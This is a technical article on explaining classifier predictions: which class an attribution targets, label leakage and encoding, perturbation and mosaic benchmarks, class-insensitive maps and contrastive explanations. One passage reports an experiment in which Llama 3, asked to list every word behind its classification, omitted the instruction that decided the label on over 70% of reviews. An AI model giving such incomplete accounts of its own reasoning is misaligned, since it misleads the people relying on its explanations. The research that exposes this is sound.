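If an explanation can include only one feature, explaining the log-probability of A selects $x_2$ and SHAP-KL selects $x_1$. Here $x_1$ gives a better picture of the prediction, because it rules out C and leaves A and B level, whereas $x_2$ alone makes A look far ahead of B. With two features, both methods select $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the probability of A rises to 0.705. This pair has the smallest divergence of any two features. The credit for $x_3$ is close to zero because adding it moves the distribution closer to the full prediction in some combinations and further away in others.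 Explaining the whole distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that a short explanation will include the evidence against the top-ranked class.

Assuming a perfect surrogate, Jethani and colleagues also prove that, among methods that do not use the true label, the one with the highest iAUC is distribution-aware. Without the true label, a method cannot adapt its selection to it, so its expected score on an input is an average over the labels the input could have. Maximising this average is the same as minimising the KL divergence, averaged over subset sizes.

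### Ten methods on clinical data

The experiments compared seven class-dependent methods with three distribution-aware ones. The class-dependent methods were LIME, SHAP, SHAP-S (SHAP applied to the surrogate instead of the original model), FastSHAP, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The distribution-aware methods were SHAP-KL, FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X, an earlier method that trains a network to select features.

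The first of three models detected right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from electrocardiograms (ECGs), with 2,163 test recordings. The second graded diabetic retinopathy on a five-level scale from photographs of the retina, with 2,500 test images. The third used hospital discharge summaries to predict readmission within 30 days, with 584 test summaries. Grad-CAM does not apply to the text model, and REAL-X failed to train on the text.

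When the class-dependent methods explained the ground-truth class, many of their inclusion curves rose above the level for the complete input, on all three datasets. Leakage could produce this pattern, as Lemma 1 allows, but so could an imperfect surrogate, for instance one that predicts better from a few features than from many. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that the two causes are hard to separate. They therefore compare these results with those of the distribution-aware methods, for which Lemma 2 rules out leakage and leaves surrogate error as the only cause of any excess. FastSHAP-KL on the retinal images and SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries rose slightly above the complete-input level, but by less than the class-dependent methods, so they conclude that leakage caused most of the class-dependent methods' excess.

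This check is sensible, but it assumes that the surrogate is about equally wrong on the subsets that different methods choose. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024), a later paper from the same group, cites the retinal experiment as a case where a poorly estimated model made small subsets score higher than the full input.

The results were closer when all the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class. The most informative comparisons are SHAP-S with SHAP-KL and FastSHAP with FastSHAP-KL, because the methods in each pair differ mainly in their target. The table gives each method's iAUC, including results from a further test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday images in ten classes.

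| Data | SHAP-S (predicted class) | SHAP-KL (whole distribution) | FastSHAP (predicted class) | FastSHAP-KL (whole distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs | −0.095 | −0.073 | −0.088 | −0.075 |
| Retinal images | −1.623 | −1.596 | −1.851 | −1.400 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.614 | −0.618 | −0.627 | −0.634 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.461 | −1.008 | Not tested | Not tested |

The distribution-aware method did better in both pairs on the ECGs and the retinal images, and in the one pair on CIFAR-10. The order reversed on the discharge summaries, where the class-dependent methods did better on average and LIME and SHAP-S had the highest scores, both −0.614. The margins were small, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Random guessing would score −0.693 on this balanced two-class task, so even the best scores were only 0.079 above chance, which left little room for the methods to differ.

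The choice of method often mattered more than the choice of target. Grad-CAM scored −0.069 on the ECGs, nearly matching the best method, REAL-X, at −0.068, but it had the worst score on the retinal images, −1.988. Several of the retinal scores, including REAL-X's, were below −1.609, the score for guessing uniformly among the five grades. The test images were balanced across the grades, while 73.5% of the original dataset was normal, so the surrogate was probably biased toward predicting healthy eyes. This is another reason to give the retinal results less weight.

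Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods over class-dependent methods that use the true label. They write that it is not clear whether distribution-aware methods are preferable to methods that explain the predicted class.

### When a single class is the right target

Jethani and colleagues also defend class-dependent methods when the user wants to know about one particular class and explains it for every input. Their example is a model that predicts which molecules inhibit the growth of a bacterium. A chemist wants to know which parts of a molecule make inhibition more likely, and learns little from a summary of the whole distribution. Because the explained class is the same for every molecule, the choice of class gives no information about any one of them.

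The iAUC is a poor test of such explanations because it gives high scores to subsets that reproduce the whole distribution. Jethani and colleagues leave open what a better test would be. They recommend that readers who see an explanation of a single selected class also look at the explanations for all the other classes, although they doubt that many people could do this.

Another limitation is that the iAUC compares the surrogate's output with the dataset's labels. Puli and colleagues distinguish explaining data, which means finding features that predict the real label, from explaining a model, which means finding features that predict the model's output. A feature that the classifier ignored could have a good iAUC because it predicts retinopathy. Someone asking why the model chose a class needs an explanation of the model, and the labels used to grade that explanation should come from the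 model's predicted distribution.

### Information in the choice of features

An explanation can also reveal a class by its choice of features, regardless of their values. Puli and colleagues call this encoding. They imagine a method that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither feature is relevant to the diagnosis, but anyone who learned the pattern could predict the diagnosis as accurately as from the full record. Formally, an explanation encodes when knowing which features it selected helps to predict the label even after the values of those features are known.

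Encoding does not require the true label, so explaining the top-ranked class does not prevent it. Lemma 2 still holds, and the explanation cannot predict better than the full input, but it can predict much better than the displayed values justify.

The problem first appeared in methods that train a selector network to pick features and a predictor to classify from them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), which introduced REAL-X, proves that the selector can classify the input itself and encode the answer for the predictor in its choice of features. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the result to cases where the label depends only on which side of a threshold a feature falls, and finds that two methods of this type, L2X and INVASE, can still leak. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues built explanations of film reviews using nothing from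 the classifier except its predicted labels. A surrogate-style evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy when shown only 10 tokens, and 92.5% with longer explanations.

Distribution-aware methods can also encode. Puli and colleagues made composite images in which a colour on the left determines whether the upper or lower animal on the right supplies the label. REAL-X, which could select one patch, always chose the relevant animal rather than the colour, so a reader could not tell why that animal counted. They found a similar omission when they asked the language model Llama 3 to classify short reviews and list all the words behind its choice. The reviews contained two adjectives, and some ended with an instruction to swap them. On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied.

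Negative credit causes a related problem in tests that retrain the classifier. In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the tester deletes the highest-ranked features from every image, trains a new model on what remains and treats a large drop in accuracy as a sign of a good explanation. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) point out that features with negative credit remain in the images. These features often belong to the object itself and have negative credit only because they support another class more strongly, so the retrained model can learn to recognise the object from them.

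In Cai and colleagues' tests on three small image datasets, Integrated Gradients and two simpler gradient methods all did worse than random deletion under ROAR when 90% of features were removed. When the tester instead kept the highest-ranked features and deleted the rest, Integrated Gradients did better than the other two on all three datasets. But the shape of the retained region could itself help the retrained model identify the class, because a well-trained model's predictions on its training images nearly always match the labels. Jethani and colleagues make this general objection to retraining, which is why they use a surrogate trained on random masks.

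### Why benchmarks report the predicted and ground-truth classes separately

Perturbation tests that do not retrain the model also require choosing a class. In a positive perturbation test, the tester masks pixels from the most to the least relevant and expects the score of the class to fall quickly. In a negative test, the tester masks the least relevant pixels first and expects the score to stay high. The *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* describe two versions of every test, with masking in steps of 10%. The "predicted" version tracks the class that the model originally ranked first, and the "target" version tracks the ground-truth class.

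This practice follows earlier work on transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches and use attention weights to combine them. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) ran perturbation tests for both the predicted and the ground-truth class. It compared its own method, which can explain any class, with methods such as attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers and gives one map per image regardless of the class. When the model misclassifies an image, rollout uses the same map for both classes, while a class-specific method can produce a different map for each. The ground-truth test can therefore reveal an advantage of class-specific methods. *TensorLens* (2026) uses a similar perturbation scheme.

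Since the two versions differ only on misclassified images, any gap between their averages comes from those images. For a model that is wrong on 20% of images, a one-point gap in the averages means an average gap of five points on the misclassified images. Pooling the two versions would hide this difference.

The ground-truth version can also be harder to interpret. One measure in the Barkan supplement is the average percentage drop in the class's score after masking. On a misclassified image, the ground-truth class may start with a probability of 0.02. A fall to 0.01 then counts as a 50% drop, the same as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

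Earlier work found that perturbation measures can also differ between predicted classes, so an average over those classes may depend on how often the model predicts each one. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) investigates these differences with synthetic data.

Perturbation tests can fail to detect when an explanation omits contrary evidence, or even give it a better score for doing so. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) compares a method that can assign negative relevance with GAE, a later method by Chefer and colleagues. The first method gave negative relevance to the region showing a competing class, a zebra. The negative test therefore masked this region first, and recognition of the explained class initially improved, as it does in the toy model when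 $x_3$ is removed. On the positive test, the two methods scored almost the same. GAE gave the zebra some positive relevance, but less than it gave the explained object, so the object was still removed first.

### Near-ties

When two classes have almost the same probability, a tiny change in the input can swap their ranks. An explanation that always targets the top-ranked class then explains a different class, with no sign that the class has changed.

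In the toy model, A and B tie when $x_2$ is half of $x_3$. With $x_1$ and $x_3$ kept at 1, reducing $x_2$ from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers A's probability from 0.483 to 0.478 and raises B's from 0.478 to 0.483. The attributions for the log-probability are as follows.

| $x_2$ | Class explained | Attribution to $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | A (top-ranked) | 0.078, 0.264, −0.239 |
| 0.49 | B (top-ranked) | 0.079, −0.234, 0.259 |
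| 0.49 | A (kept fixed) | 0.079, 0.256, −0.241 |

If the target follows the top-ranked class, $x_2$ and $x_3$ exchange roles, but the attribution barely changes if the target stays fixed at A. Both the model and the attribution method have behaved smoothly. Even so, a test that measures how much explanations change under small disturbances would record a large instability unless the tester fixed the class in advance.

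With only two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of one is the gradient of the other with every sign reversed. For the patient with a 52% predicted risk of death, the top-ranked class is death, and a display of supporting words would show the findings that raise the predicted risk. If one more reassuring line in the notes lowered the prediction to 49%, the top-ranked class would become survival, and the display would switch to the findings that lower the predicted risk. The two displays could have no words in common, although the prediction had changed by only three percentage points. Always explaining the risk of death would avoid the switch, and printing the explained class and its probability beside the highlighted words would at least alert the clinician to it.

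## What changes when a lower-ranked class is explained?

Every class has a logit, so a user can request an attribution for any class, even a low-ranked one. In the toy model, the logit attributions are (2, 1, 0) for A, (2, 0, 0.5) for B and (0, 0, 0) for C. But a map for an unlikely class has to be interpreted differently, and some methods return nearly the same map for every class.

### Choosing the classes

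The user can name the class to explain, as with Captum's `target` option. A developer whose model mistakes a wolf for a husky might request the "wolf" map to find out what, if anything, counted towards the correct answer.

The user can also request the $k$ classes with the highest probabilities. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* does this for a classifier with 1,000 classes. Its setting `outputs=shap.Explanation.argsort.flip[:4]` sorts the outputs from largest to smallest and keeps the first four, which in the example are American egret, crane, little blue heron and flamingo. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input, lets the user either list the labels to explain or specify how many of the top-ranked labels to explain.

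A top-$k$ rule returns $k$ classes even when the model is almost certain of one. Keeping three classes in the toy model would include C, which has a probability of only 0.030. With a probability threshold of 0.1, the user would get maps for A and B only. A threshold makes the number of maps vary between inputs. Softmax probabilities sum to one, so at most nine classes can exceed 0.1. For a blurred photograph with 1,000 possible classes, there may be none above the threshold.

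### Models that can assign several labels

All of these rules assume that the classes compete. A multi-label model usually has no softmax. It passes each logit through its own sigmoid function,

$$P_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-S_c}}$$

so the probabilities do not have to sum to one, and several labels can be likely at once. The gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla \log P_c = (1 - P_c)\,\nabla S_c$$

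which contains no other label's logit. If the toy model used sigmoids, the probabilities of A, B and C would be 0.953, 0.924 and 0.5. The log-probability attributions would be (0.095, 0.047, 0) for A and (0.152, 0, 0.038) for B, in the same proportions as the logit attributions. The third feature would no longer count against A. With the softmax, switching from the logit to the log-probability changed which feature got the most credit, but with sigmoids it only changes the overall size of the numbers.

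Such models are often used on chest X-rays. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, has labels for 14 observations, and the same patient can have an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. A radiologist needs a map for each finding, regardless of which has the higher probability. A benchmark that compares Grad-CAM with radiologists on this collection therefore uses a separate map for each of ten findings on every X-ray. A finding's rank matters little here, but its probability still matters, because Grad-CAM tended to match the radiologists' outlines better in the benchmark when the model gave the finding a higher probability.

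### What a map for an unlikely class means

A logit map for a lower-ranked class shows which parts of the image raise the logit for that class, but it does not establish that the class is present. A dark patch under a sports car might slightly raise the logit for "sloth bear". The "sloth bear" map would then highlight the patch, even if the model gave that class a probability of one in a million.

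In the toy model, the logit attribution for a class can stay the same even when the class becomes much less probable. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 4 raises the logit of A from 3 to 6 and lowers the probability of B from 0.366 to 0.029. The logit of B stays at 2.5 and its attribution stays at (2, 0, 0.5), because $x_2$ does not occur in its formula. The log-probability attribution for B changes from (0.060, −0.604, 0.317) to (0.005, −3.873, 0.485), and the large negative value for $x_2$ shows that it has made B unlikely.

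Class C is an extreme case because its logit is always zero, so no feature gets credit for it. At the original input, its log-probability attribution is about (−1.94, −0.60, −0.18). All three features count against C because each raises the logit of A, B or both. A display that shows only positive credit would be blank for both scores, for the logit because no feature affects it and for the log-probability because every feature lowers it.

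### Why a 3% class can look as convincing as a 60% class

Software usually rescales a heat map before displaying it. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024), for example, divides each map by its largest absolute value. This keeps zero at zero and puts every value between −1 and 1, but it removes the overall size of the attribution.

The table shows the effect on two attributions for a softmax probability, one explaining A at the original input and the other explaining B after $x_2$ rises to 4. The last column shows the values after removing negatives, as Grad-CAM does, and dividing by the largest value that remains.

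| Class | Probability | Attribution to $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Displayed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original input | 0.604 | 0.036, 0.239, −0.111 | 0.15, 1, 0 |
| B, with $x_2 = 4$ | 0.029 | 0.000, −0.113, 0.014 | 0.01, 0, 1 |

The largest positive value for A is about 17 times the largest for B, but each map has one feature at full brightness. The display also no longer shows the strong evidence against B.

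Scaling each map separately can mislead even when both maps explain the same input. With $x_2 = 4$, the logit attributions are (2, 4, 0) for A and (2, 0, 0.5) for B. The first feature contributes 2 to each logit, but after scaling its brightness is 0.5 in the map for A and 1 in the map for B.

Using one colour scale for all the classes would fix that distortion, but readers still couldn't tell how likely B is, because the logit attribution for B is the same whether its probability is 37% or 3%. The display should therefore give each class's probability beside its map.

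### Methods that return the same map for every class

Class sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when a different class is explained. Some early methods had almost no class sensitivity. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) compared ordinary gradients with DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, two methods that produce much cleaner pictures.

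The three methods differ in how they pass gradients back through a ReLU. An ordinary gradient becomes zero wherever the ReLU was off. DeconvNet ignores whether the ReLU was off and replaces negative gradients with zero. Guided backpropagation applies both rules. When Nie and colleagues changed the class being explained for a photograph of a tabby cat, the ordinary gradient map changed greatly, but the other two maps stayed almost the same. They then picked two random classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two classes' maps. The average distance was much larger for ordinary gradients than for either of the other methods.

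Nie and colleagues' theory starts with a three-layer convolutional network with random weights. A random filter responds to an image patch only if it partly resembles the patch, so the average of all the filters that respond looks much like the patch. An ordinary gradient adds up these filters using both positive and negative class weights, so they largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights. With enough filters, it then approximately reconstructs the input image, whichever class the user selected. Training changes which patches get through, and those without edges tend to drop out. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is also much the same for every class.

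However, a method can produce very different maps for different classes without being good. Ordinary gradients also changed a lot between classes in a VGG-16 network with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related failure in several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. The common $z^+$ rule divides a unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones, so each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of class can change the scale of the map but not its pattern.

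The explanations of two different classes can become nearly identical within a few layers. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. Explaining the first class starts with relevance (1, 0), and explaining the second starts with (0, 1). One layer down, the relevances are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After five layers, they are (0.5002, 0.4998) and (0.4998, 0.5002).

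Sixt and colleagues saw the same thing in VGG-16. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. They also compared the map for the ground-truth class with the map for a random class on 200 images. They used an image-similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

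DeepLIFT was the only method with modified backward rules that did not converge. It propagates differences from a reference input, and its positive and negative credit can affect each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues kept the two separate, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that discarding or isolating negative credit causes the failure. Contrastive relevance propagation makes the final map more sensitive to the class by subtracting a map for the other classes, but Sixt and colleagues found that the underlying convergence remains.

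Some explanation maps ignore the chosen class. This problem may have gone unnoticed partly because the standard image datasets label a single object class per image. When there is only one object to highlight, such a map can still look right. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), existing theories mostly explain individual behaviours, and none yet accounts for all of them.

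### Comparing the top two classes

Sixt and colleagues' theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, which uses ordinary gradients. But Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) found in *CASE* that Grad-CAM and several related methods often highlight the same pixels for different classes.

Williamson and colleagues' test compares a map for the top-ranked class with one for the second-ranked class. It calculates what share of the brightest 5% of pixels is the same in both maps. A method passes if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a statistical test for paired data, shows that the median overlap is below 50%. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those the model classified correctly. The table gives the results for models trained on ImageNet.

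| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| AblationCAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| ScoreCAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The test is easy to pass. Two sets of pixels picked at random would overlap by about 5%, so a method that produced pure noise would pass. The pass marks also don't show how far below 50% the overlap was.

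Every method passed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues used its last convolutional layer, but only CASE and ScoreCAM passed when they used the final normalisation layer. They attribute the difference to the convolutional layer's sparse, selective features, since fewer than 20 of its channels were active on average for each class. However, each layer in DenseNet-201 adds only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so fewer than 20 active channels is not especially sparse, and maps from the last convolutional layer leave out most of what the classifier uses.

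CASE, their remedy, removes the part of the gradient that a class shares with its rivals. It first looks up the classes that the model most often confuses with the explained class $u$ on validation data. It averages the gradients of those classes to get $\bar\gamma$, and then subtracts from the gradient of $u$, $\gamma_u$, the part that points in the same direction:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\gamma_u \cdot \bar\gamma}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

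The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. CASE multiplies the result by the layer's activations, adds up the channels and removes negative values.

In the toy model, the logit gradients for A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. They are similar because $x_1$ has a weight of 2 in both. If B is the only contrast class for A, the gradient for A changes from (2, 1, 0) to (0.118, 1, −0.471). If A is the only contrast class for B, the gradient for B changes from (2, 0, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.8, 0.5). The new gradients have a cosine similarity of −0.87. The similarity always changes sign but keeps its size when two classes are each other's only contrast, so the more alike the original gradients are, the more opposed the new ones will be.

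CASE is therefore almost bound to do well on a test that scores maps on how much they differ. To check whether the remaining features matter to the prediction, Williamson and colleagues also masked the brightest pixels and measured the fall in the model's confidence. On ConvNeXt, the average fall was 0.205 for CASE and 0.192 for Grad-CAM, which is not a statistically significant difference. No method differed significantly from CASE on DenseNet or ResNet. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM did significantly better, with falls of 0.154 and 0.147 against 0.132 for CASE. CASE made the maps more distinct but did not do consistently better or worse on the masking test.

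### Mosaics with a different class in each tile

The second-ranked class often looks like the first. The images in *CASE* include a green lizard whose second-ranked class is "American chameleon" and a water ouzel whose second-ranked class is "oystercatcher", and all four classes in SHAP's example are wading birds. If a photograph contains one lizard, the evidence for both kinds of lizard has to come largely from the same pixels, so a faithful method could easily produce an overlap of more than 50% between the two explanations.

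Mosaic tests reduce this difficulty by placing photographs of different classes side by side. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The grid pointing game, a test that they took from earlier work, explains the class of each tile in turn and calculates

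$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive credit inside tile } i}{\text{positive credit in the whole mosaic}}$$

A perfect score is 1, and a method that spread its credit evenly would score 0.25.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did poorly at the pixel level, where positive credit was almost as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it. Grad-CAM did well at the last convolutional layer, where people normally use it. But the other two methods did about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them at that layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from explaining only the last part of the network.

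Layer-wise relevance propagation did well at every layer, which seems to contradict Sixt and colleagues. However, Rao and colleagues used the $z^+$ rule only in the convolutional layers, and used a rule that keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers. Sixt and colleagues had examined similar combinations on VGG-16 and found that the last layers could make whole regions brighter or darker but could not change the detail within them. Changing the brightness of whole regions is enough to do well on a mosaic, since the score depends only on which tile receives the credit.

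Fresz and colleagues used mosaics with two tiles from the explained class and two from elsewhere, so an even spread would score 0.5. They compared an easy set, with tabby cats and sports cars, with a hard set containing two similar breeds, the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. The methods put a much smaller share of their positive credit on the correct tiles in the hard set. Fresz and colleagues point out that a low score has two possible causes. The explanation method may be poor, or it may be accurately describing a model that cannot tell the classes apart. They recommend considering the model's accuracy alongside the score. (High scores also need care, because a method that credited a single pixel in the correct tile would score perfectly.)

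### Is the method at fault, or does the model use shared features?

Rao and colleagues found a way to separate the two causes. One of their mosaics has dogs of two different breeds in opposite corners. Occlusion credited both dogs when explaining the logit for only one breed. Hiding the second dog did lower that logit, so the credit accurately described the network, even though the mosaic test counts it as an error.

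They then passed each tile through the network separately and gave each its own classifier, so that no other tile could affect its output. Any credit a method assigned outside the tile was therefore a mistake. Occlusion and the gradient methods assigned almost none there. Grad-CAM did worse than before because Rao and colleagues had placed a second photograph of the explained class in the opposite corner. Grad-CAM uses each channel's average gradient, so it highlighted both photographs, although only one could influence the output.

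Even when the method works correctly, its score on a mosaic can depend on something that has no effect on the predictions. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) took a network with fixed weights and built two final layers for it, whose weights differed by the same values for every class. The softmax cancels this difference, so both versions gave identical probabilities for every image. When layer-wise relevance propagation was used to explain the class "bighorn", one version scored 65.7% on the mosaic test and the other 11.9%.

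Gairola and colleagues also trained final layers with sigmoids, treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Adding the same amount to every class's logit then raises the probabilities of the wrong classes, which the training penalises. The resulting maps put more of their credit on the correct object across several kinds of network and many attribution methods. Whether a logit map is specific to its class therefore depends partly on how the last layer was trained, and that layer may be less than a tenth of the model.

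The choice of score can have just as large an effect. For A and B in the original toy model, $x_1$ gets the most credit in both logit attributions, so a test that compared only the top feature would show complete overlap. With the log-probability, $x_2$ gets the most credit for A and $x_3$ for B, so the overlap is zero. The cosine similarity between the two attributions drops from 0.87 to −0.97, even though the model, input and attribution method are the same. An attribution method could therefore fail a class-sensitivity test because the user wanted to know what separates the classes but chose a score that includes everything they share.

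Removing the shared feature shows whether it affects both logits. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the logits of A and B by 2 each, so it belongs in both logit attributions. Sixt and colleagues tested guided backpropagation differently. They replaced the weights in the last layer of VGG-16 with random numbers, which changed the network's predictions, but the guided backpropagation map stayed the same.

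## How is one class explained against others?

A user who wants to know why the toy model prefers A to B can explain the difference between the two logits:

$$S_A - S_B = (2x_1 + x_2) - (2x_1 + 0.5x_3) = x_2 - 0.5x_3$$

Gradient times input for this score is (0, 1, −0.5). The shared feature $x_1$ contributes nothing, $x_2$ favours A and $x_3$ favours B. The contributions add up to 0.5, which is A's lead over B. This kind of score is called a contrastive target, and B, the class that A is compared with, is called the foil.

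For a pair of classes, subtracting log-probabilities gives the same explanation as subtracting logits, because both log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels. Anything else added to every logit cancels too. The difference also avoids the problem of saturation. Multiplying the toy features by ten changes its attribution to (0, 10, −5), whereas the attribution for the log-probability of A almost vanishes. Subtracting the probabilities themselves gives a different result. At the original input, the attribution is (0.014, 0.460, −0.227), so $x_1$ keeps a little credit for taking probability away from C.

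### The foil decides the question

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists several kinds of foil used in earlier work: all other classes combined, any single other class, the runner-up, a class the user picks, and the prediction of a smaller model. The table shows how much the choice of foil matters for class A in the toy model.

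| Foil | Question | Attribution to $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| B, the runner-up | Why A rather than its closest rival? | 0, 1, −0.5 |
| C, picked by the user | Why A rather than C? | 2, 1, 0 |
| B and C, weighted equally | What sets A apart from the average of the others? | 1, 1, −0.25 |
| B and C, weighted by probability | What sets A apart from its likely rivals? | 0.152, 1, −0.462 |

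The credit for $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 2, although the explained class is A in every row. Software can find the runner-up automatically, but the runner-up varies between inputs, and the foil can switch without warning when two classes nearly tie for second place. A foil picked by the user stays fixed but may be a poor choice. For example, C's logit is always zero, so using C as the foil gives the same attribution as explaining A's logit alone.

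Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, found the same problem in real images. They took a photograph that the network classified as a bull mastiff and computed a contrastive Grad-CAM map for each of the 999 possible foils. The map for "why bull mastiff rather than golf ball?" highlighted the dog's face, as did the maps for "minibus" and most of the other foils. An ordinary Grad-CAM map also highlights the face, so these foils add nothing. When the foil was a boxer, a similar breed, the map highlighted the snout.

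For a classifier, the score is minus the log-probability of the foil, which is close to the predicted class's logit minus the foil's when the predicted class has nearly all the remaining probability. A user can also choose the predicted class as its own foil. The map then shows what keeps the model from being fully confident, and in a photograph of a dog and a cat it highlighted the cat.

A foil can also be a number. Prabhushankar and colleagues explained a model of image quality, which rated a compressed photograph of a lighthouse 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The map for "why 0.58 rather than 0.75?" highlighted the lighthouse, and the map for "why 0.58 rather than 1?" also highlighted the cliff and parts of the sky. Each map uses the gradient of the squared error $(f-Q)^2$, where $f$ is the rating and $Q$ is the foil. This gradient is $2(f-Q)\nabla f$, so for a single $f$, changing $Q$ changes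 its size and sign but not its pattern. The two maps probably differ because the network rates the image patch by patch, so each patch has its own value of $f$.

*DiffCAM* (Li, 2025) replaces the foil class with a reference group of examples, which may belong to the same class as the image. A user could then ask how one photograph of a husky differs from photographs of other huskies, a comparison that a difference between class scores cannot express.

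### Contrastive relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation often returns nearly the same map for every class, so it is an obvious method to extend with a contrast between classes. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) adds a second backward pass to provide that contrast.

1. Pass the zebra logit back to the pixels with ordinary relevance propagation. This gives a map $R$ whose values add up to the logit.
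2. Construct an opposite, "non-zebra". The first version, CLRP1, spreads the same total evenly over all the other output units. The second version, CLRP2, keeps the zebra unit but reverses the sign of every weight leading into it.
3. Pass this total back to the pixels to get a second map, $R_{\text{dual}}$.
4. Subtract the second map from the first and set negative values to zero:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

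Both maps sum to the same total, so Gu and colleagues can subtract one from the other without rescaling. An earlier contrastive method normalised its maps first, so the result depended on the brightest pixel, which could be noise.

The toy model shows how the subtraction works if B is the only other class. Relevance propagation divides A's logit of 3 into (2, 1, 0). Dividing the same total in proportion to the inputs' contributions to B gives (2.4, 0, 0.6). The difference is (−0.4, 1, −0.6), and only $x_2$ remains after the last step, which is sensible because $x_2$ receives relevance for A but none for B.

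Explaining B against A shows a weakness in the method. B's logit of 2.5 divides into (2, 0, 0.5), and the same total assigned to A divides into (1.667, 0.833, 0). The difference is (0.333, −0.833, 0.5), so $x_1$ appears as evidence for B over A, even though it raises both logits by the same amount. This happens because $x_1$ makes up 80% of B's logit but only 67% of A's. Because the totals are equal, the differences always sum to zero, so unless the two maps are identical, some region will be positive for any class, even one that the model considers very unlikely.

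Gu and colleagues tested the methods on the VGG16 classifier, using photographs that contained both zebras and elephants. Ordinary relevance propagation highlighted both animals whichever class it explained. Both contrastive versions highlighted only the animal whose class was being explained, even when the photograph showed a herd of each. Across many images with several objects, the contrastive maps always differed between classes, but they did not always make sense to a person.

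The numerical tests provide weaker support. Gu and colleagues covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch at the brightest point of each map and measured how far the activation of the ground-truth class fell. On AlexNet, the fall was 0.162 for ordinary relevance propagation, 0.209 for CLRP1 and 0.203 for CLRP2. On VGG16, the figures were much closer, at 0.371, 0.384 and 0.391. Guided backpropagation scored highest on VGG16, at 0.448, although its maps hardly change with the class. A method can therefore do well on this test by finding the main object, without separating one class from another. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps.

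### Mean, maximum and weighted contrasts

CLRP1 treats every other class equally. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), argue that likelier rivals should count for more. If $\phi_c$ is the attribution for the logit of class $c$, a contrast for class $t$ has the form

$$\phi_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \phi_s$$

where the weights $\alpha_s$ add up to one. The mean contrast gives every rival the same weight. The max contrast gives all the weight to the strongest rival. In the weighted contrast, each rival's weight is its softmax probability after the explained class has been left out:

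$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{S_k}}$$

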